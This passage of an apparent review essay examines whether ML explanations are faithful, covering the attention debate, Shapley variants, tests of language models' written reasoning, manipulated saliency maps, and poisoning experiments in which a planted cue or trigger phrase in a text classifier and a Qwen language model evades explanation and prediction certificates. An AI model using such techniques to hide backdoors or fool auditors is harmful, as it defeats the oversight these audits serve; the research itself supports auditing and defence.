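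Kindermans and colleagues tested the same kind of shift on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They recoded the pixels from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 and adjusted the first layer to match. Plain gradients did not change. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros, but not when it was a black image, because the black image's pixel values shifted with the data. Shifting the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant changed the integrated gradients for every baseline they tried. So a method can give functionally equivalent networks the same explanation and still give different explanations for what is, in practice, the same decision rule.

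### The assumption behind many faithfulness tests

Research on language has often relied on a stronger principle, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reviewed how researchers test whether explanations are faithful, and identified this principle as an unstated premise, which it called the Model Assumption. The paper set out the premise so that others could debate it, and did not defend it.

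The assumption is that models reason alike if and only if they predict alike. It is hard to dispute that models which reason alike predict alike, if a reasoning process fixes its result. The separation argument is against the converse, that models which predict alike reason alike. A defender could reply that f and f′ do not predict alike, since they disagree once someone ticks the box. This reply answers Theorem 1, but networks that compute the same function by different steps are still counterexamples, unless "reasoning process" just means the function. The reply also makes the assumption useless in practice, because nobody can check whether large models agree on all inputs.

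Jacovi and Goldberg derive two tests from the assumption, and only one of them depends on the disputed claim. Under that test, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The earlier models x₁ and x₂ make the same decisions on the data because their two features are always equal there. Interventional Shapley values correctly show that each model uses a different feature, so they would fail the test if it compared decisions only on the data. Conditional Shapley values would pass because they give both models the same explanation.

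The other test applies to explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a decision tree fitted to a network. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the network. If they disagree, the tree does not describe the network's reasoning correctly. This conclusion assumes only that equal reasoning gives equal predictions, which is hard to dispute. But high fidelity does not show that the tree is faithful to the network's reasoning, because that inference assumes that equal predictions imply equal reasoning.

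A related premise about a single model, the Prediction Assumption, holds that the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It implies that explanations are unfaithful if they differ between similar inputs with similar decisions. The function max(x₁, x₂) is a counterexample. The inputs (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01) are close and give the same output, but the output comes from x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second, so a faithful explanation has to differ between them. Tests based on this premise measure how stable explanations are when the input changes, which is a different property from faithfulness.

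Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space.

### The attention debate

A dispute about attention weights shows how much depends on these assumptions. It concerns networks in which an encoder takes a text and produces a vector h_t for each word. An attention module then gives the words weights α_t that sum to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted average Σ α_t h_t. Many researchers presented heat maps of these weights as showing which words mattered to the prediction.

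Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37 with a recurrent encoder, in which each word's vector also reflects the words around it, and about 0.65 with a simple encoder that treats words separately.

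"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether a trained network could make the same prediction with different attention weights, keeping the rest of the network fixed. One test shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. Another searched for the weights furthest from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but an alternative set emphasised "was" and gave the same predicted probability of 0.01 for a positive review. Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. Such cases were common, but changing the weights did alter the prediction when a network detected diabetes in hospital notes, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

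Alternative weights are so easy to find because the score in a two-class model is a weighted average of the scores that the individual word vectors would get. If all of those scores lie between −5 and −4, any weights give a probability between 0.007 and 0.018. A recurrent encoder can produce such similar scores by spreading the evidence from one word across the vectors of many others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two main objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, a trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Second, they argued that attention offers one explanation, and finding another does not refute it ("existence does not entail exclusivity").

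They also ran new experiments. Giving every word the same weight barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) on two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that results on those datasets could not settle the question, since the models barely needed attention. For the other datasets, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible from the originals. Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that reads words without their context. The table gives results for one setting of the training objective. The distance between attention weights can be at most 0.69.

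| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, imitating model | Distance between their attention weights | F1 of simple network, original weights | F1 of simple network, imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

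The imitating models largely overcome the objection about detached weights. On three of the four datasets, a complete trained model can perform about as well as the original with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. They consider the last two columns more important, where the imitator's weights are usually poor guides. But this comparison measures whether the weights pick out words that are informative about the label. It doesn't show which words either recurrent model used, and the imitator itself predicts well with its own weights.

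I think detaching the attention weights from the module that computes them is less of a flaw than Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest. Comparing two trained models gives evidence against attention as an explanation only if equal predictions imply equal reasoning. The two models may reason differently, and each set of weights may describe its own model correctly. Replacing the weights inside one model doesn't require that assumption. If we read the heat map as showing that the prediction depended on attending to "waste", and moving the attention elsewhere leaves the prediction the same, then that reading is false for that model. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the remaining doubt, that the attention module might never produce the substituted weights.

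The objection to requiring exclusivity holds if a heat map is meant to show only one sufficient basis for the prediction, because several heat maps can then be right at once. Jain and Wallace would still want the model to highlight every such basis. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the exclusivity requirement is well defined if an explanation is meant to show which inputs were responsible for the output.

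### True to the model or true to the data

The same disagreement arises over Shapley values. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither interventional nor conditional removal of features is right in general. Interventional removal is "true to the model" because it gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores, while conditional removal is "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. The two give the same result when the features are independent.

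Their example of when an explanation should be true to the model is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, up to ten of them. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The experiment illustrates what interventional Shapley values are for, but its result was almost guaranteed, because setting one feature of a linear model to its average changes the score by exactly that feature's interventional Shapley value.

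For the opposite case, they used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response from the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model. Such a model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones. A biologist in this position doesn't care which gene the model happened to keep, because many models fit the data equally well and the goal is to find genes worth testing.

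A biologist can get much the same benefit by changing the model. When Chen and colleagues fitted a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, interventional values also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting this model took seconds, while the calculations for conditional removal took six hours.

Conditional values can also credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years in US health survey data on 25,535 people. Their model did not use body mass index, but conditional removal still gave it credit because it is correlated with the features the model did use. This credit is misleading as a description of the model, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a lender has dropped a protected characteristic and kept close substitutes for it.

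Equal predictions on the data should imply equal explanations when the explanation is about the world that produced the data, but not when someone will deploy the model and needs to know what it would do if its inputs changed. Certification is a use of the second kind, which supports Shakhovska and colleagues on the principle. Chen and colleagues also think that being true to the model is the better choice for most uses of explainable AI.

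*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which measures how the prediction would change if someone changed a feature in the world, including through that feature's effects on other features. The earlier income-only and credit-only scores, x₁ − 1 and 2x₂ − 1, agree when credit record is always half of income. Suppose that higher income causes the better credit record. For the applicant at (2, 1), the income-only model then gets causal values of (1, 0), because changing the credit record would not raise income. The credit-only model gets (0.5, 0.5), because raising income would also raise the credit record. This method therefore also gives different explanations to models that agree on the data, but it needs a causal account of how the features are related. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of method as a source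 of controversy.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model's written reasons are part of its output, so two models with equal outputs give equal explanations, but those explanations may not be equally faithful. Suppose that everyone with a high income in the lender's data also has a good credit record. One language model approves applicants because of their income, another because of their credit record, and both write that steady income decided the matter. If the prediction law includes the text, the two models have the same prediction law and the same explanations, but the explanation is true only of the first model.

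Researchers usually test a model's written explanations by changing the input and watching the output. Some insert words that change the model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions them. Others suggest a wrong answer in the question and see whether the model follows the suggestion without mentioning it. To test a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, they may cut it short, add mistakes, reword it or replace it with dots. If the answer stays the same after they add a mistake, they infer that the model was not relying on its stated reasoning.

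In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare outputs with other outputs, so they can only measure whether a model is consistent with itself. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. A favourable result is also provisional, because the next change to the input might reveal an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model, and that even then it is unclear how closely the two processes would have to match.

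The comparison covered 11 openly available models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1 per cent and 65 per cent of the explanations from Meta's LLaMA 2 7B passed as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, hardly changed its answers in response to the edits in five of the tests. It scored 100 per cent on the two that reward an unchanged answer and 0 per cent on the three that penalise one.

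They also propose a measure called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two sets of contributions. If two words contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to the answer but 0.4 and 0.6 to the explanation, the measure is 0.92. On the sentence task, it was −0.08 for the basic version of Mistral 7B and 0.18 for the version trained to follow instructions. The LLaMA 2 models showed a similar pattern, but the Falcon models did not, and there was no clear trend with model size.

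Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency. A model could score high on it and still give a false explanation, for example if it relied on the applicant's income for both its decision and its explanation but wrote that credit record was decisive.

Their argument is strongest for explanations that describe intermediate steps. If a model writes that it first added two numbers and then compared the total with a threshold, its outputs alone cannot show that it did so. But many written reasons are claims about inputs, such as that income mattered and the broker did not. An auditor can test that claim by changing only the broker box on the application. If the decision changes, the claim is false, whatever happens inside the model. The disagreement among the tests does not undermine this, because an explanation can satisfy one necessary condition and violate another.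 The GPT-2 results are more damaging, because they suggest that some tests mainly measure how sensitive a model is to edits.

Another approach scores an explanation by how well it helps people predict the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output without access to the model. If the explanation is a written reason, people should guess the output for a different input, because a written reason often gives away the output for the input it explains. For example, a reason that mentions income should help people predict the model's decision about an applicant who earns less. This approach tests something users need, and it doesn't require defining what counts as a reasoning process.

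Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using a different measure, whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and perform better, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how it made its decisions.

Scores based on predicting behaviour also depend on which inputs the researchers choose. If all the inputs come from the certification distribution, the score depends only on the prediction law, with the explanation text counted as output, so it is itself a prediction-side certificate. The two language models that both cite income would get the same score, although one uses credit record. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test an applicant with a high income and a poor credit record, and the lender's data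 contain no such applicant.

How much an observer can learn from a model's written reasoning may also vary between models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, which means it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing. A chain of thought can become less monitorable without becoming less faithful, because it can leave out more of the computation, and so cause an observer to miss more, without stating anything false.

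## Experiments that hold predictions fixed and change the explanation

The separation proofs use two models whose predictions agree exactly. With trained networks, experimenters can usually make the predictions only approximately equal, so it matters how large the remaining difference is and how they measured it. It also matters whether the explanation test would have flagged the change at its own threshold, since a score can change considerably without crossing it.

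### Retraining a network to change its heat maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three image classifiers already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on a loss with two parts:

loss = classification loss + λ · (penalty on the heat map).

One version of the penalty pushed the heat map towards the frame of the picture, whatever the picture showed. Another lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and a third moved the heat map's centre of mass. The manipulations targeted either layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. The table gives the share of 10,000 validation images on which these three manipulations moved the targeted heat map past a threshold that Heo and colleagues chose.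 The accuracy figures also cover a fourth manipulation, described below.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success against Grad-CAM | Success against LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% | 81–96% | 88–100% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% | 67–100% | 62–83% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% | 73–98% | 27–54% |

The fourth manipulation swapped the heat maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in composite pictures that contained both objects. When it targeted LRP, it worked on about 95 per cent of test pictures for VGG19, a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

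These experiments did not hold predictions fixed. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and the standard error of an accuracy figure on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is about 0.2 points, so anyone who knew the original model's accuracy would have noticed most of these drops. Heo and colleagues worry about a regulator who receives only the manipulated model and has nothing to compare it with. They trained an income classifier whose LRP scores gave high importance to race and sex, then manipulated it so that those scores fell nearly to zero while accuracy barely changed.

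They also checked whether the manipulation had changed what the network relied on or only what the heat map showed. For one DenseNet121, they removed pixels from 10,000 images in the order given by the original heat map, and the predictions of the original and manipulated networks deteriorated almost identically. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated heat map did less damage than removing them at random. So the manipulated network apparently still used much the same pixels, and its new heat map was false. This evidence covers one network and one kind of manipulation, and images with missing pixels lie off the support. Still, it points the opposite way from Theorem 1, where a changed gradient correctly reveals a planted weight, because the changed heat map shows only that someone has tampered with the explanation and nothing about the decision.

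Anders and colleagues kept the predictions closer to those of the original network. Their loss penalised differences between the outputs of the original and manipulated networks, and between the heat map and a target picture of the number 42. On two sets of small greyscale images and one of colour photographs, the heat maps reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The mean squared difference in predicted probabilities was of the order of 0.001, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.03, though a few images may have changed much more. A single manipulated network produced misleading heat maps under three methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

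### Defences against manipulation

Averaging makes heat maps harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 per cent of top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses) to make SmoothGrad's maps look convincingly wrong. But adding random noise to a manipulated network's weights did not undo the manipulation or expose it.

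Anders and colleagues derived a defence from their own theorem. Equal predictions on the data fix the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface, so they discard the perpendicular part. In theory, this projection makes the two networks' explanations identical, and in practice they looked very similar. Even a network trained specifically to manipulate the projected explanations had much less success. The surface is difficult to find. For the greyscale images, a flat surface fitted through each image's nearest neighbours was good enough. The colour photographs were too sparse for that, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and the computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect the estimate to be difficult and to need a lot of computation for collections like ImageNet.

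This defence would remove the evidence that Theorem 1 relies on. If no applicant in the lender's data ticked the broker box, the box's direction is perpendicular to the data, and projection sets its entry in the gradient to zero. Both models then have the gradient (0.6, 0.8, 0), and F is 1 for each. Projection stops a bank from using an irrelevant gradient to hide discrimination against real applicants, but it also removes a weight that has not yet affected anybody. An auditor worried about both problems could examine the projected gradient and the part that projection removes separately.

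### Heat maps that survive random weights

An explanation can also fail in the other direction, by staying the same when the model has changed completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. This makes the network's predictions worthless, so a useful explanation of them should change.

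Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative entries to zero as it passes the gradient back through each unit, hardly changed, and neither did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar pictures. A certificate that compared Guided Backpropagation maps with a reference could therefore approve a network with random weights, which any accuracy test would reject.

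For integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the apparent effect of randomising the weights depended on the measure. After many layers had been randomised, the maps still looked like the original picture, and rank correlations that ignored signs stayed high. When Adebayo and colleagues took signs into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The maps still resembled the picture because a product with the input is zero wherever the input is zero, so a white digit on a black background shows through whatever the weights are. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes this disagreement between measurements and appearances.

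F also doesn't depend on the gradient's sign, because the sensitivity profile in Theorem 1 averages the gradient's absolute size. Reversing the sign of every weight and the constant in the lender's model reverses every decision but leaves F at 1, whereas measuring accuracy would reveal the change.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. The networks were over 95 per cent accurate on the training data but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

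Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these results partly reflect the choice of task. When a picture contains only a digit, highlighting the digit may be correct for a trained network, and a random network that represents its input reasonably well may highlight it too. Similar maps would then be weak evidence about the method. They designed tasks on which the right answer differs from the obvious one. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both to 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each picture showed two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and its maps differed visibly from those for an untrained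 network.

The objection answers the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. The method is still not safe for certification, because its maps of ordinary digits do not distinguish a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that passing such tests is a weak requirement, which both of the methods they compared can meet. Researchers still use the randomisation test as positive evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as suggesting that the model uses the highlighted regions. But Grad-CAM also passes the test, and Heo and colleagues made it highlight the border of the image.

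### A planted cue in a text classifier

Shakhovska and colleagues tested their proposal on 30,066 messages posted between January and June 2026 in eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A logistic regression on 6,000 features, each a fragment of three to five characters, predicted from a message's text whether it would be among the most or the least forwarded third. They measured explanation drift, S, as the cosine distance between the model's attribution profile and a reference. They certify a model if S is at most 0.20 and conformal coverage is at least 0.88.

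To attack the classifier, they planted a rare cue in a fraction ρ of the heavily forwarded training messages. They then appended the cue to rarely forwarded messages and counted how many the classifier misclassified as heavily forwarded.

| ρ | Attack success | S | Validation accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9% | 0.098 | 73.3% | 89.9% |
| 0.15 | 66.1% | 0.105 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
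| 0.35 | 76.8% | 0.120 | 78.5% | 89.6% |
| 0.60 | 84.1% | 0.150 | 82.3% | 89.3% |
| 0.80 | 88.4% | 0.177 | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The predictions changed here too. Accuracy rose by 16 points because the validation messages also contained the cue. At ρ = 0.8, a rule using only the cue would correctly classify four-fifths of the heavily forwarded messages and all the others, for an accuracy of about 90 per cent. The classifier's accuracy was similar, at 89 per cent.

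Shakhovska and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same attacked distribution, so the conformal guarantee kept coverage constant at about 0.90 whatever the classifier had learned. The average size of the prediction sets would have been a more informative check.

The explanation certificate would not have detected the attack. S never reaches 0.20, so every model in the table passes, including the one that the attacker controls 88 per cent of the time. Lowering the limit would not help much, because models trained on clean data can have a higher S than the poisoned ones. In the preprint's main experiment, clean models trained on 2,400 messages had an S of 0.18, and those trained on 1,200 had 0.238. A limit strict enough to reject the most heavily poisoned model would reject both. Comparing models with the same amount of training data might allow a tighter limit, but there would be very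 little change in S to detect at ρ = 0.15, where attack success has made 63 per cent of its total rise and S only 9 per cent.

Shakhovska and colleagues call S "the only measured quantity that tracks the capture", citing a correlation of 0.79 with attack success. That correlation is based on five attack strengths, and its approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.99. In the same table, validation accuracy has a correlation of 0.80 with attack success. Shakhovska and colleagues call accuracy misleading because it improved. That is fair if the person monitoring it treats any rise as good news, but an unexplained jump of 16 points could also prompt an investigation.

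The formula for F shows why it is so easy to stay under the limit. For a linear model, S reaches 0.20 only when the planted weight is three-quarters of the combined length of the other weights. In the lender's case, a weight of 0.7 on the broker box gives an S of 0.18 and raises the refused applicant's score from −0.4 to 0.3, which is enough for approval.

The attacker can add more to the score by spreading the change across several features. If k features always occur together and share a planted addition of W equally, their weights have a Euclidean length of only W/√k. An eight-letter word with a space at each end contains 21 fragments of three to five characters. With 21 features that occur together instead of the one broker box, a change to the lender's model could add 3.4 to the score before S reached 0.20, compared with 0.75 for a single feature.

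The attribution profile contains better evidence than S. As ρ grew, the cue's share of the total attribution rose steadily, and half of the 20 features whose attributions had increased most were fragments of the cue. Someone reading that list would have had a good chance of spotting the cue. Reducing 6,000 features to a single angle discarded most of this information.

A control experiment comes closer to the conditions of Theorem 1. Shakhovska and colleagues certified the poisoned models on clean January messages, in which the cue never appears, and then attacked the models. Attack success rose from 0.24 to 0.89, while coverage measured at certification fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. A routine check on clean data can therefore pass a model that is easy to hijack. Contrary to their Corollary 1.2, the experiment is not quite an instance of the theorem, because training on poisoned messages can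 change all the weights and so the predictions on clean messages. Coverage cannot establish that those predictions stayed the same, for the reason already given.

### A planted phrase in a language model

Both certificates failed more clearly under the same attack on a language model. Shakhovska and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small openly available model, to the forwarding task by training a classification layer and a small set of additional weights. They planted a trigger phrase in a fraction of the examples from one class. To explain the model's predictions, they computed integrated gradients for the input words and summed them over a fixed set of clean messages, producing one profile for the whole vocabulary.

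On clean messages, coverage stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 at every poisoning level. Attack success rose from 0.39 without poisoning to 0.99 at ρ = 0.2 and 1.00 at higher levels. The starting figure is high because the unpoisoned model often misclassifies messages containing the trigger phrase. The audit of explanations did not reveal the trigger because none of the clean messages contained the phrase, so its share of the attribution was close to zero whatever the model had learned about it.

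Shakhovska and colleagues report this openly and treat it as a boundary case. They consider it consistent with Theorem 1, which concerns what information is available at certification. They add that certification requires structural information "whenever such information becomes observable", which is a considerably weaker claim than the title of their preprint, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. In this experiment the explanation certificate could not replace the prediction certificate either, and an auditor holding both would have learned nothing about the trigger. They did not audit inputs containing the phrase. Such an audit might well have found the trigger, but so would comparing the model's predictions with and without the phrase.

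The poisoning results come from a single training run at each level, so small differences between levels mean little. The rise in attack success from 0.39 to 0.99, however, is too large to attribute to chance. The model's explanations were also unstable without an attack. S was at least 0.20 for every training set size and varied widely between runs. Applied as written, the certificate would have rejected clean models about as often as poisoned ones.

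### Drift and scarce data

The preprint's main empirical argument, which does not involve an attacker, is that the two certificates fail under different conditions, so neither can replace the other. Shakhovska and colleagues trained classifiers on between 300 and 4,000 January messages and tested them on messages from January to May. With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 0.933 in January to 0.815 in May, while S stayed at 0.18. On the January test messages, cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised S from 0.128 to 0.33, while coverage stayed above 0.90. Reddit posts from 2019 to 2023 about climate change showed the same pattern.

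Much of this independence follows from the definitions. S depends on the trained weights, which do not change when new messages arrive, so drift could not have affected it. For a given training size, S is the same in every month of the preprint's table and every year of the Reddit table. Coverage is guaranteed on fresh data from the calibration period at every training size, so scarce training data would not have changed it much. January accuracy, another measure of the predictions, did fall, from 0.867 with 4,000 training messages to 0.724 with 300.

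Coverage and accuracy were both unexpectedly high in January, which makes the drift look larger. A valid split-conformal procedure aimed at 0.90 should give coverage of about 0.90 on new January messages, but coverage with 4,000 training messages was 0.953. Accuracy was 0.867, compared with 0.791 for the classifier trained on 4,000 correctly labelled messages in a separate experiment on mislabelled training data, and this gap grows with the size of the training set. This could be because the January test messages included some of the training messages. If so, part of the fall between January and February is not drift. The substantial fall in coverage from 0.891 in February to 0.810 in May, at the same training size, would be unaffected.

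A high S under scarcity means that the explanation is unstable when the training data change, not that it is wrong. A linear classifier's weights are an exact account of how it computes its score, and Shakhovska and colleagues confirmed that the attributions add up correctly to within rounding error. A classifier trained on 300 messages has different weights from the reference, and its explanation describes them correctly.

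The certificate's limit of 0.20 on S does not mean the same thing in all of these experiments. With 300 training messages, logistic regression on 6,000 text fragments had an S of 0.33 and failed. Compressing the same fragments into 100 dimensions lowered S to 0.15, and logistic regression passed. On eight standard text datasets, using features from a pretrained language model, S was still about 0.27 at the largest training size of 1,500 examples, so most of those models, and perhaps all, would probably have failed.

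### Pruning and the prediction of errors

The explanation certificate seems to give its earliest warning when a model is pruned. Shakhovska and colleagues took a classifier trained on 2,400 messages, set the smallest 70 per cent of its weights to zero to imitate running it on cheaper hardware, and tested it on messages from March. S was 0.26, which was beyond its limit, while coverage was 0.88, just within its limit. Coverage fell below 0.88 only when they removed at least 85 per cent of the weights.

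But the order of these failures is uncertain. In the main experiment, unpruned classifiers with the same amount of training data had an average coverage of 0.872 in March, which already counts as a failure. The difference of 0.008 between the two averages may only reflect which training runs went into each, yet it is enough to change which certificate fails first. S was 0.18 before any pruning, so it was already close to failing.

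Shakhovska and colleagues also propose a monitor that works without labels, to show an operator that a deployed model is getting worse before its mistakes are known. They say it combines input drift, explanation stability and the model's uncertainty. Across five periods, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit. If the periods were ordered at random, a correlation of at least 0.60 would occur about one time in six, and one of at least 0.90 about one time in 24. The monitor values in the preprint's supplement are the model's average uncertainty on incoming messages, computed from its predicted probabilities alone, without explanations. S could not have helped to track one model over time, because it does not change after training.

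A more direct test measures how much explanation stability improves predictions of a model's error. The figures are R², the share of the variation in error that each set of signals accounts for.

| Dataset | Prediction signals | Explanation signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 0.748 | 0.142 | 0.755 |
| Reddit | 0.569 | 0.246 | 0.672 |

Explanations add almost nothing on Telegram and a moderate amount on Reddit. S does much better in the preprint's full Telegram table, which covers five months and five training sizes, but there it mostly reflects how much data the model was trained on, which its developer already knows. A linear regression on the table's 25 points accounts for 66 per cent of the variation in error using coverage alone, and 96 per cent using coverage and S. S takes only five values in the table, one for each training size, and the regression still accounts for 95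 per cent when the logarithm of the number of training messages replaces S.

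## Differences among models that were trained normally

In most of the experiments above, someone set out to change the explanation or plant a cue. Ordinary training also produces models that predict about equally well but have different explanations, because the random starting weights, the sample of data and the training settings all affect the resulting model. A lender that retrains its model every month has to deal with these differences even if no one is trying to deceive.

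Studies of these models usually match them on accuracy. This is a much weaker condition than an equal prediction law, as the two repayment models with 70 per cent accuracy showed, so the explanations may differ simply because the predictions do. The studies therefore cannot confirm the separation theorems, but they do show how much models with the same accuracy can differ.

### Retraining on slightly different data

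In 2022, Black, Leino and Fredrikson found that attributions change with the random seed, and Brunet, Anderson and Zemel found that attributions differ among models that the training data do not distinguish. Meyer and colleagues cite both papers and adapt measures of agreement from the second for their study of retraining.

The experiments used networks with five layers of 50 units and three tabular datasets, covering life expectancy by country, loan applications and personal income. For the loan and income data, they compared a base network with ten others, each trained after adding a little Gaussian noise to the training inputs. For life expectancy, they compared a network trained on data from before 2012 with one trained on all years. Every retrained network started from the same random weights as its base network, so the results concern changes in the data, not in the random seed.

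The first figure in each cell of the table below is the average share of a case's top five features that are also in the other network's top five with the same sign. The second is the share of cases in which all five features and their signs match. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature sets.

| Explanation | Life expectancy (18 features) | Loans (23 features) | Income (6 features) |
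|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.61 / 0.03 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.59 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.61 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.32 |

For loans, the gradient's top five matched completely for only about one applicant in a hundred, but this is a strict test, because a swap between the fifth and sixth features is enough to fail it. The first figure is less strict, but it depends on the number of features. With six features, any two top fives share at least four, so 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. With 23 features, picking five at random and giving them random signs would score 0.11. The 0.55 for loans is well above that, but nearly half of the reasons an applicant received would still be missing from the new top five or have the opposite sign.

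Some of this disagreement may come from random sampling in the explainers. LIME, kernel SHAP and SmoothGrad can give different answers when run twice on the same network, and the table does not separate this noise from differences between the networks. The input gradient involves no sampling, so its disagreement comes from the networks alone. For the other methods, a researcher can measure the noise by explaining one network twice. Suppose repeated runs on one network differ by a root mean square of 0.07, and runs on two networks differ by 0.10. If the sampling errors are independent and equally large for both networks, the networks themselves differ by √(0.10² − 0.07²), or about 0.07.

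SmoothGrad is much more stable under retraining than the plain gradient, probably because averaging over noisy copies of a case smooths out abrupt changes in slope. This stability doesn't establish faithfulness, because two networks can have the same average slope around an applicant but different slopes at the applicant's own values.

Meyer and colleagues also explain in theory why retraining moves gradients. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the network's weights before and after retraining, d the total distance between matched points in the two datasets, L the Lipschitz constant of the first network, and γ the strength of weight decay. Then

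‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √( L·d / γ ) + C,

where C is a small constant that depends on the problem. The average change in the input gradient is at most this distance multiplied by the average rate at which the gradient responds to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, they show that this rate is limited by the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, which is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. More weight decay and a smoother activation function should therefore make explanations more stable.

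The proof assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and that training on a given dataset always finds the same minimum. The second assumption rules out differences between seeds, so the theory applies best to fine-tuning, where the retrained network starts from the old weights. Meyer and colleagues present the bounds as a guide to which choices help, not as numerical estimates.

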